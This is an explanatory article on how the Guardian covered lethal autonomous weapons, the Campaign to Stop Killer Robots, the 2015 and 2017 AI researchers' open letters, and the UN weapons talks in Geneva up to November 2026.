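# The Guardian's coverage of lethal autonomous weapons and the campaign against killer robots

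## The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the Guardian's early reports

A lethal autonomous weapon, which campaigners and newspapers call a killer robot, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2013 but have not agreed on a binding definition. In April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots) in London to have the weapons outlawed before armies acquired them. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, has covered both the weapons and the campaign, and it published warnings about armed robots several years before the coalition existed.

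Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above is close to the one in Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which he wrote for the UN Human Rights Council in April 2013, when he held that post. Heyns noted that the US Department of Defense and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch both endorsed his report's definition. It depends on who picks the target, so a remotely piloted drone falls outside it no matter how much of the flying is automated. The MQ-9 Reaper, for example, can take off, land and travel to a set point by itself,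 but a person decides whether it fires, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017).

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, is a harder case because it responds to threats automatically. Human Rights Watch classed it as "automatic" rather than "autonomous". An automatic system follows fixed commands in a predictable setting, usually to defend against objects rather than people, whereas an autonomous one works in open surroundings, where, Heyns warned, its actions may be unpredictable.

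This is a difference of degree, and specialists have drawn the line in different places. The philosopher Robert Sparrow counted cruise missiles and torpedoes as autonomous weapons of a very limited kind in *Killer Robots* (2007). Noel Sharkey, a Sheffield roboticist who later co-founded the campaign, told the technology news site Verdict that one could call Iron Dome autonomous, but a person is always there to switch it off. Heyns wrote that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, but a few lines later he listed Israel's Harpy, a fire-and-forget weapon that finds, attacks and destroys radar transmitters and that already fit the definition, read literally.

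In AI-enabled targeting, software proposes or ranks targets and people approve them, so the software is not in itself an autonomous weapon. How much control this approval gives people depends on how much time and information they have. Heyns argued similarly that a human supervisor who can override a robot is effectively out of the loop if the robot decides in nanoseconds, using data the supervisor cannot inspect.

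### The coalition and its demand

Sharkey and a few other specialists had set up the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009. In New York on 19 October 2012, ICRAC and six other groups agreed to campaign together. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* lists the other six: Human Rights Watch, the British group Article 36, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Two more groups, one from Japan and one from the women's peace movement, joined the steering committee before the public launch on 23 April 2013. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign.

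Several of these organisations had already helped win treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and they meant to use the same method again. Their nearest precedent was the 1995 protocol that pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. The launch statement, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, through an international treaty and national laws. It did not ask armies to give up drones or artificial intelligence. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*, a "friendly" robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square, and Admiral Lord West, at a briefing inside Parliament, called the idea of artificial intelligence doing the targeting "quite abhorrent".

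Human Rights Watch argued in 2017 that a complete ban would be clearer, easier to enforce and more stigmatising than regulation, which would leave governments holding the weapons and tempted to misuse them. The coalition's position has since changed, and Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, which lists more than 300 member organisations in over 75 countries, describes the goal as a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. The coalition has consistently called for meaningful human control, the standard that a person must understand and decide on each use of force. States and campaigners still dispute exactly what this standard requires.

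### The case for a ban and the replies to it

The campaigners' legal argument starts from international humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians outweighs the military advantage. The campaigners argue that both rules require human judgement. A soldier has to recognise that someone is wounded or trying to surrender, and a commander has to weigh a target whose value keeps changing. Sharkey wrote in a 2012 paper that a robot's cameras, lasers and infrared sensors may reveal that something is a human but not much else. The campaigners conclude that fully autonomous weapons could not obey the law.

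Defenders of the technology answer that machines should be compared with real soldiers, who often break the law, and that machines might do better. Heyns, who reported both sides at length, conceded that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and that they do not rape. A robot can also move closer to an unknown figure and hold its fire until someone shoots at it, while a frightened soldier may shoot at once. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Some lawyers argued that armies might even have a duty to use such a machine if it outperformed people.

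Heyns took a position between the two camps. A weapon that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that has to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. This weakens the case for a total ban more than the case for limits, since it suggests that some uses could be lawful. But his position, like the campaigners' claim, depends on a forecast about software, and he put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the weapons.

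The campaigners argue that the law deters crimes only if somebody can be held responsible for them. A robot cannot be, because it has no moral agency, and each of the people involved could escape liability. A commander is liable for crimes that he or she knew of or should have foreseen, but an autonomous weapon may do something nobody foresaw. Programmers and manufacturers each contribute one part of a system that no single person fully understands. Victims could sue, but they would have to do so in a foreign country and usually without the money for it. The campaigners conclude that if nobody can be held responsible, the weapon is inherently unlawful.

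The reply is that governments can close the gap by writing rules. Heyns listed several options: naming the responsible person before each deployment, fitting recording devices and reviewing every lethal use, dividing liability among those involved, or holding the state to account in place of the individual. Robots can also leave a digital trail, which soldiers seldom do. These proposals seem workable, at least in principle, but they imply that something new is needed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that existing law is enough.

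The moral argument is that whoever decides to kill must be able to understand what a life is worth and bear the weight of taking it, and that machines can do neither. They should therefore not make the decision, even against enemy soldiers and even if they save lives on average. Heyns called this an overriding consideration, meaning that if it holds, no level of technical competence can justify the weapons. Opponents reply that if these machines would reduce deaths on all sides, rejecting them means failing to protect life. Heyns answered that human soldiers bring depravity to war but sometimes also mercy, and that a machine built to meet the minimum standard will never exceed it. The two sides disagree about whether the number of deaths settles the matter, which better sensors cannot resolve.

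The campaigners also feared that the weapons would set off an arms race and make governments readier to start wars, because their own soldiers would stay at home. Critics objected that the same argument would apply to smart bombs and anything else that reduces casualties. Heyns thought that removing the risk to one's own side was different from lowering it, because without that risk "war" begins to look like one-sided killing.

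### The Guardian's coverage up to 2018

*No Evil Robots*, a web page opposing armed machines, lists a Guardian article by Pete Warren from October 2006, "Launching a new kind of warfare". In August 2007 the paper published Sharkey's comment piece "Robot wars are a reality", prompted by the first armed battlefield robots in Iraq. Sharkey wrote that the machines about to be given decisions over human life were "not bright enough to be called stupid", and called for international legislation, according to the extract in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007). Years later Sharkey told a House of Lords committee that the public warnings had begun with this piece. In September 2010 the paper reported on an ICRAC meeting in Berlin, as ICRAC noted at the time. In *America's mindless killer robots must be stopped*, a column of 3 December, Sharkey (2012) went further and demanded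 prohibition.

When the campaign went public two months later, its best-known scientist was already a Guardian columnist. Tracy McVeigh's *Killer robots must be stopped, say campaigners* reported the news in February 2013 in the Observer, which was then the Guardian's Sunday sister paper. An ICRAC notice with the same title, which reprints the opening, dates the article Sunday 24 February. A Mines Action Canada media list gives the 23rd, which may be the day the article went online.

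McVeigh reported Sharkey's forecast that autonomous weapons would be "available within the decade", which could mean by 2020 or by 2023. The war in Ukraine has since tested it. The forecast is consistent with Sharkey's earlier estimate, in TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*, that a robot able to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away, because a weapon can pick its own targets long before it can pick them well. Sharkey was worried about the period in between.

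One of Sharkey's examples was weaker. Common Dreams (2013) quoted the report's interview with Sharkey, in which he said the American X-47B would take "autonomous armed combat anywhere in the planet". Weeks later, Heyns described the same aircraft as a prototype for demonstrating autonomous navigation and automatic take-off and landing on carriers.

The passages that the campaign, ICRAC and Common Dreams reproduced from McVeigh's news report give the views of two campaigners, Sharkey and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Because these sites were sympathetic to the campaign, their extracts are poor evidence of how much space McVeigh gave to critics. According to ICRAC's *Robot warriors*, a BBC report on the same dispute set the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams and the writer Peter Singer against two Georgia Tech roboticists, Arkin and Henrik Christensen.

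The opposing view in the Guardian's next big story came from the British government, which had held it for two years. When Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council in May 2013, Britain was the only state to speak publicly against a ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That year the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt said that the technology had potentially "terrifying" implications but that Britain "reserves the right" to develop it to protect troops, TimesLIVE reported in *Killer robots ready to suit up* (2014).

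In April 2015, states met in Geneva for a week of expert talks under the CCW, and Owen Bowcott reported in the Guardian that Britain still opposed a ban ("UK opposes international ban on developing 'killer robots'"). Sources differ on when his article was published, but it was most likely 13 April, the day the talks opened. The Independent's *UK government backs international development of 'killer robots' at UN* quoted the Foreign Office's words to the Guardian at 12:38 on 14 April, so Bowcott's article was out by that morning.

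The Foreign Office told the Guardian that international humanitarian law "already provides sufficient regulation for this area". It added that Britain was not developing such weapons and that its armed forces would always keep weapons under human oversight. Campaigners had lobbied the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, on 8 April, and his reply went further. Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* quotes his letter as saying that a fully autonomous weapon that met every requirement of Britain's targeting process was beyond current technology and "beyond even that envisaged for the future".

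These reasons conflict. If no foreseeable machine could pass Britain's own checks, a ban would have placed almost no further limits on Britain. Burt's phrase about reserving the right is one possible explanation for the refusal. Article 36 objected instead that only a few states carry out the national weapons reviews on which the British position relied. Bowcott's headline was at least fairer than the Independent's, because opposing a ban is very different from backing development, and the Foreign Office had denied developing anything.

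The same week, The Guardian published an unsigned editorial, "The Guardian view on robots as weapons: the human factor", which the archive site NewsSniffer stores. The Guardian reported that optimists thought the technology was 20 to 30 years away, then asked whether it was already too late to ban it. It pointed to existing systems in which a person approves the computer's choice but may have only half a second to do so. It also conceded the other side's best argument, that machines cannot hate or lie about their motives, and that a programmer might trace a fatal error and correct it, whereas a war criminal deceives even himself. The editorial called the ambition to control such robots right but did not endorse a treaty.

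Some of the detail is imprecise. The Guardian described a South Korean robot patrolling the border with the North, whereas Human Rights Watch described stationary gun towers. More seriously, the editorial writer took comfort that no weapon yet decides for itself when it should be deployed, which hardly anyone in the debate was asking about. Under the definition Heyns used, people still decide to activate an autonomous weapon but give up the choice of target.

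By that autumn, researchers had published their own open letter, and Sharkey had appeared in the Guardian again, complaining about the pace of the UN talks. Common Dreams (2015) repeated Sharkey's statement that governments were testing autonomous systems in the meantime and that contracts already existed for "swarms of autonomous gun ships".

Mattha Busby's news report of August 2018, "Use of 'killer robots' in wars would breach law, say campaigners", returned to the legal case just before another round of talks in Geneva. By then campaigners were relying more on the Martens Clause, a rule more than a century old. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". This gave campaigners a legal argument that would hold however good sensors became,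 because it depends on what people find tolerable. As evidence of public conscience they could cite a European Parliament vote of 534 to 49 for a ban, and appeals from Nobel laureates and religious leaders. But a government that believes existing law already covers autonomous weapons, as Britain did, can say that the clause does not apply.

The World Economic Forum commentary *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (May 2018) dismissed "over-hyped, catastrophic visions" of killer robots and noted the lack of a definition for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that the 88 states meeting in Geneva could agree only to recommend more talks, with Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States strongly opposed to any new treaty.

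## The open letters of 2015 and 2017

Until the summer of 2015, most of the people calling for a ban on killer robots were campaigners, lawyers and a few roboticists such as Sharkey. Many AI researchers joined them on 28 July 2015 with an open letter, and the founders of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies published another in August 2017. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, helped organise both letters. Samuel Gibbs reported on them for the Guardian, in articles that NewsSniffer stores. Both articles name Elon Musk in the headline and present the demand as broader or firmer than the one the signatories made.

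### The researchers' letter of 2015

Walsh released the first letter in Buenos Aires, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, hosted the text and checked the signatures. More than 1,000 researchers had signed by the launch. By mid-January 2016 the list had grown to 3,037 researchers in AI and robotics and more than 17,000 other people, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The signatories included Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, with 21 of his staff, and more than 14 current or former presidents of the field's professional associations. The campaign noted that much of the press attention went to Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve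 Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) opens with a definition much like the one Heyns used, under which an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet set criteria is autonomous but a cruise missile is not. The researchers thought autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". They mentioned the familiar arguments that robots spare their owner's soldiers and so make war easier to start, but didn't try to settle them. Their case rested on the danger of an arms race and partly on self-interest. They wrote that most AI researchers have no wish to build weapons, and that those who do could provoke a public backlash against the whole field.

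The researchers asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which is narrower than the comprehensive ban the campaign had demanded in 2013. The word "offensive" could allow defensive machines such as Iron Dome, and "beyond meaningful human control" could allow any weapon that a person properly supervises, however automated. The researchers defined neither term, so it is hard to tell how much their ban would have covered. But they did not want to keep AI out of armies altogether, since they wrote that it could make battlefields safer "without creating new tools for killing people".

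Gibbs's article of July 2015, *Musk, Wozniak and Hawking urge ban on warfare AI and autonomous weapons*, omits much of this. Taken literally, the headline's "warfare AI" would include software for navigation, supply and field medicine. The picture came from *Terminator*, and its caption referred to "military AI development", which is just as broad. Gibbs's first sentence is much better because it quotes "offensive autonomous weapons", but Gibbs left out the condition about meaningful human control.

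Gibbs also made smaller changes. The researchers had written that AI could make battlefields safer for "humans, especially civilians", which Gibbs changed to "military personnel". That reverses the emphasis on a subject where much of the argument is about protecting civilians. He also presented the point about making war easier to start as the researchers' own, although they had only listed it among other people's arguments. One quotation joins two passages in reverse order. In the letter, the prediction that autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" depends on a major power pushing ahead with them. Gibbs gave that condition in an earlier paragraph, but the quotation itself reads like an unconditional forecast.

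About two hours after publication, the Guardian made the first of three changes that NewsSniffer recorded, correcting only "Buenos Aries" to "Buenos Aires".

### How well the arms-race argument holds up

The researchers argued that if one major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant power would be able to mass-produce them. The researchers expected some to reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of a particular ethnic group. They compared the weapons to the Kalashnikov, a rifle that states made in such numbers that almost any armed group can now get one.

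If the weapons are cheap and easy to make, a ban on them is hard to enforce. Gibbs added to this problem by writing that AI "will be difficult to monitor", which the researchers had not said. The addition is reasonable, but it counts against their conclusion at least as much as for it.

Two signatories acknowledged difficulties with a ban in *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2017 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Mary-Anne Williams, a Sydney roboticist who signed the 2015 letter, called enforcement "highly problematic" and noted that people can already launch a bomb from an off-the-shelf drone. She also worried that if a country such as Australia could not build defensive robots, it would be exposed to others that ignored the ban. The 2015 letter asked for a ban only on offensive weapons, which partly addresses her concerns, but the same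 quadcopter could guard a base or attack one. Ryan Gariepy, a Canadian roboticist who signed the 2017 letter, had not found a feature that outsiders could easily check to distinguish a fully autonomous weapon from a semi-autonomous one.

I think the argument survives this in a weaker form, because the Kalashnikov spread mainly through state factories.

A ban that kept armies from ordering autonomous weapons in bulk would cut off the largest supply, even if it didn't stop hobbyists. Gariepy hoped the UN talks would have a similar effect. If they led states to agree that wars should not be fought this way, governments would come under pressure not to use the weapons, even without a specific ban. The protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent for a ban, but armies gave up little by accepting it, and autonomy is useful to them in almost everything they do.

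The claim that a race is "virtually inevitable" once a major power pushes ahead is less well supported, because the researchers simply asserted it. They also assumed that the race had not begun. In the Fortune article *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, Morris (2017) pointed to work at Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE Systems and wrote that the race was arguably under way. If so, a ban could at best have slowed it. The forecast of "years, not decades" has proved more accurate, since by 2026 drones with some autonomy had become an important part of Ukraine's defence.

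### The founders' letter of 2017

Walsh released the second letter in Melbourne on 21 August 2017, at the opening of the same conference. The UN's new Group of Governmental Experts was due to begin formal talks on autonomous weapons that day, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because some states had not paid their contributions. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that the organisers wanted to show that industry shared the researchers' concerns and to tell the public that the talks had stalled "for the want of a few hundred thousand dollars".

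The organisers counted 116 founders of companies from 26 countries. Gariepy signed first (Clearpath Robotics, 2017). Until then, his company, Clearpath, had been the only one to call formally for a ban.

The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) is under 300 words long. It does not use the word "ban", and a government that preferred a code of conduct to a treaty could have agreed with every sentence. The founders welcomed the new UN group, offered it technical advice and regretted the cancelled meeting. They asked states to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race", to protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and to avoid their destabilising effects. They warned of wars fought faster than people can follow, of weapons in the hands of despots and terrorists, and of hacked weapons. They ended by imploring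 states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

The University of New South Wales described the same letter differently in its press release, *Killer robots*, saying that the founders were urging the UN to ban the use of the weapons internationally. In the release, Gariepy called for a ban on developing the weapons, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, called for a treaty. When IEEE Spectrum asked Walsh what the closing plea meant in practice, he said an international ban was "likely the best way". So Walsh, the organiser, read the letter as a call for a ban, but the text left the method open. The softer wording may have made it easier for company founders to sign, though none of the organisers gave that as a reason.

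*Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (Gibbs, 2017) followed the press release but went a little beyond it. The release used "outright ban" to describe what 19 states had already called for, not what the founders wanted. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the letter, also presented it as a call for a ban, in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*. But on the day the letter was released, Morris wrote in Fortune that the founders wanted "strict oversight" and that the letter was "more circumspect" than the release, although his article's headline used the phrase "total ban". The Guardian's headline roughly matched the views of Musk and Hassabis, who had both signed the 2015 letter, but it overstated what people who signed only in 2017 had endorsed.

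The word "leads" has even less support. The copy that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots circulated lists the signatories by country, which puts Musk near the end, among the Americans. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, whom Gibbs named as the other leader, appears twice, apparently by mistake. The press release does list Musk first and Suleyman second in a short selection of signatories, which is probably where the idea came from. Gibbs quoted both Walsh and Gariepy without telling readers that Walsh had organised the letter or that Gariepy had signed it first.

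Gibbs also wrote that the founders wanted "morally wrong" autonomous weapons added to the list of weapons banned under the CCW. The phrase comes from one signatory, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who said in the press release that the international community should handle autonomous weapons as it had "some other morally wrong weapons (biological, chemical, nuclear)". The word "other" implies that Bengio thought autonomous weapons were wrong too, so Gibbs did not distort Bengio's opinion, but he attributed it to all 116 founders.

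In the same sentence, Gibbs wrote incorrectly that the weapons banned under the CCW include chemical weapons. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the treaty's five protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A separate treaty covers chemical weapons. Bengio's list, or Walsh's comparison in the release with "bans on chemical and other weapons", may have caused the confusion. Morris avoided the error by referring to the convention "and parallel treaties".

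The slip matters because it could easily have led Guardian readers to conclude that the founders were appealing to a forum with a record of total, verified bans, which the CCW does not have. The chemical weapons treaty forbids making and stockpiling the weapons as well as using them, and inspectors check that states comply. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, by contrast, forbids only their use and transfer.

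The Guardian had not corrected either error three months after publication. NewsSniffer recorded seven changes to the article, but a version last modified on 27 November 2017 still includes the reference to chemical weapons and still attributes the phrase "morally wrong" to the founders. It differs from the previous version only in the material around the article, such as the byline, date and sharing buttons.

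### Famous names, film stills and public opinion

Musk's prominence was normal for British reporting on AI. *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen's 2018 study for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The 2017 letter only partly fits this pattern. Its signatories were industry executives, but they asked governments to act, while the study found that coverage tended to play down public action.

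The study gives less support to the complaint that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who co-wrote it, later reported hearing that complaint from technologists in private. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, he accepted that some articles carry *Terminator* stills, but found that research on the whole describes AI coverage as positive and led by industry. In Germany, *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs* (2025) examined 818 press images from articles on AI and found that people appeared more prominently than robots. But these findings concern AI coverage in general. Articles about weapons are a small part of it, and presumably feature the Terminator much more often than articles about phones do.

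Soon after the campaign's launch, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested whether such language changed Americans' opinions. Carpenter surveyed 1,000 people through the polling company YouGov and described the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half the respondents read a question about autonomous weapons in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". A second question replaced "autonomous weapons" with "killer robots" for half the sample. The wording made almost no difference, and any effect was within the survey's margin of error. Nearly 40% of respondents were strongly opposed to the weapons.

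Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the films' effect in an experiment they summarised for the politics site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular science-fiction films and series and asked which they had seen. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect across the sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if the film questions came first, but this held only for the heaviest viewers.

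These results are fairly good evidence that a scary label does not create the opposition, but weaker evidence about the effect of the Guardian's picture. Nobody in the experiment read a news article under a *Terminator* still, and one survey question about films can't reproduce years of seeing the same image. The finding about heavy viewers is also harder to interpret, because the researchers did not decide who watched the films, and people who love science fiction may differ in other ways.

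Other kinds of framing do seem to matter. Michael Horowitz reported in Duck of Minerva (2016) that support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!* summarises an experiment by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf, in which respondents quickly came to support the weapons when told they would misidentify fewer targets than human operators. Mentioning command responsibility or the indignity of automated killing had little effect. If these findings are right, what a newspaper reports about the weapons' necessity and accuracy influences its readers more than its choice of picture.

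There is also a good case for using the famous names and film stills. The talks were slow, technical and short of money, and an article about Toby Walsh and the CCW would have drawn far fewer readers than one about Elon Musk. The organisers evidently agreed, since they put Musk first in their own selection. Carpenter found that the "killer robots" label seemed to affect media coverage, and campaigners told her that its main purpose had always been to attract journalists.

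Gibbs's 2017 article also gives readers more solid information about what armies were building. Under the heading "Science fiction or science fact?", Gibbs moves from the Terminator and RoboCop to real machines: a Samsung sentry gun on the South Korean border, Britain's Taranis drone, Russia's Uran-9 ground vehicle and the American warship Sea Hunter. Gibbs correctly describes the gun as fixed in place, which the 2015 editorial did not. Gibbs's claim that lethal autonomous weapons "are already in use" has little support, because Gibbs then writes that people dispute whether the gun is set to fire by itself, and most of the other machines were still in development.

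Musk's name also had a different kind of drawback, because both articles mention his warning that AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat", a fear about far more capable machines than an armed quadcopter. In the 2017 article, the warning comes immediately before a quotation from Gariepy, who was making the opposite point, that other dangers from AI might still be science fiction but autonomous weapons were "on the cusp of development right now".

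## The United Nations talks in Geneva

The expert group that the company founders wrote to in August 2017 first met that November. Nine years later, states still had not agreed on a negotiating mandate, a decision to start drafting a treaty or protocol rather than keep discussing one. They tried again at a conference in Geneva that ran from 16 November 2026 into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, but they adopted something weaker. The Guardian reported a collapse, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement".

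### How the convention makes law

The CCW dates from 1980 and is a framework for protocols, and one on autonomous weapons would be its sixth, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold writes from Geneva for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. His account of the talks is the most detailed, but it is not neutral, and part of it relies on what delegates said in the corridors.

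To create a protocol, states have to authorise negotiations, adopt the resulting text and then join individually. The first two decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 parties, even one that would never have joined, can block a protocol before drafting begins. Procedural decisions also require consensus. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, described states preventing debate at past meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking observers. The advantage of consensus is that any protocol adopted would have the agreement of the countries building the weapons.

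The parties hold a review conference every five years, as Swissinfo noted before the latest one. Their annual meetings can also set mandates, as the 2023 meeting did, so November 2026 was a less final deadline than some of the advance publicity suggested.

### From informal meetings to a draft text

The first CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons, in May 2014, was an informal gathering of experts from 87 countries, according to a Verge report reproduced in The Verge Today's *What happened at the un killer robot debate*. It ended with a decision to take up the issue again that November. The Group of Governmental Experts, which took over in 2017, had a formal mandate but also worked by consensus.

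In 2021 the group could not agree on a substantive report, so the Belgian chair had to issue the draft as a personal summary. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributed much of the failure to Russia and a few other states, particularly India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. The Sixth Review Conference that December therefore had little to build on and ended without a conclusive agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reported. Russia, India and the United States doubted that a treaty was needed, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). The United States had previously argued that the weapons could be more precise.

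In 2023, states kept the talks moving by postponing the main dispute. They told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Both camps could accept this wording because an instrument can be a binding protocol or a list of voluntary guidelines. From 2024, the Dutch chair wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots.

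The group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026, and this time adopted a report by consensus. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", and Løvold reported that American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened provisions that had wide support. But the November conference would at least start from an agreed document, unlike the 2021 conference.

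### The Seventh Review Conference

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate with a tight timetable. An expert group would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states called for a strict mandate. The Guardian reported this on 6 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Only the seven states had submitted the 25-day plan, but Bot Mutiny attributes it to "the Ireland-led group", which makes it sound like a proposal by all 50.

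Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with new protocols, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reported that the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on 29 October for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations. The resolution received 163 votes in favour, nine countries abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. It asked only for negotiations on "an instrument", so a government that wanted voluntary guidelines could have voted for it. A majority in the General Assembly also could not instruct the CCW, where an objection from Russia or the United States alone would be enough to block a decision.

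The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about its agenda. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak. In *Killer robots*, Imogen Foulkes reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Russia did object to the agenda, which delayed proceedings, and that the United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

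Most states initially backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen wanted a one-year deadline. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the text in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have returned the talks to the language of 2023. On Friday afternoon a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared. The treaty is already a framework, and nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol under it would be.

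Overnight, the supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" in stages, first accepting an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then dropping the presumption. At about 2 am, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

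States now have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they have not decided. The change of verb from the 2023 mandate matters less than it may seem. The UN committee that produced the 2024 convention on cybercrime, a binding treaty, also had a mandate to "elaborate" it, but that mandate specified a convention. The Geneva text specifies neither a treaty nor a protocol, and the states that wanted one had conceded this before Russia's last objection. The new mandate is a small step forward because the group now has to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. Any party can still block the result or insist that it be voluntary.

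### Why states disagree about binding law

The states that want a treaty say that autonomous weapons raise problems the existing rules were not written for. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, set out the main one in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). It argued that people who use such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. A commander who doesn't know this can hardly judge whether an attack will spare civilians. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's first report, France wanted a mandate that "bans completely autonomous weapons systems and regulates systems with autonomous functions". Brazil's delegate told the conference that the weapons were already in use and the rules were late.

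The United States, by contrast, largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. Britain, which took a similar view in 2015, did not join the 50-state call, although a survey for the Future of Life Institute had just found 94 per cent of British respondents in favour of a treaty. The institute campaigns for a treaty, and people often agree in surveys to "control" something dangerous. Russia's reasons are harder to establish because its mission in Geneva did not answer Løvold's questions before the conference, and most accounts of its conduct there come from its opponents.

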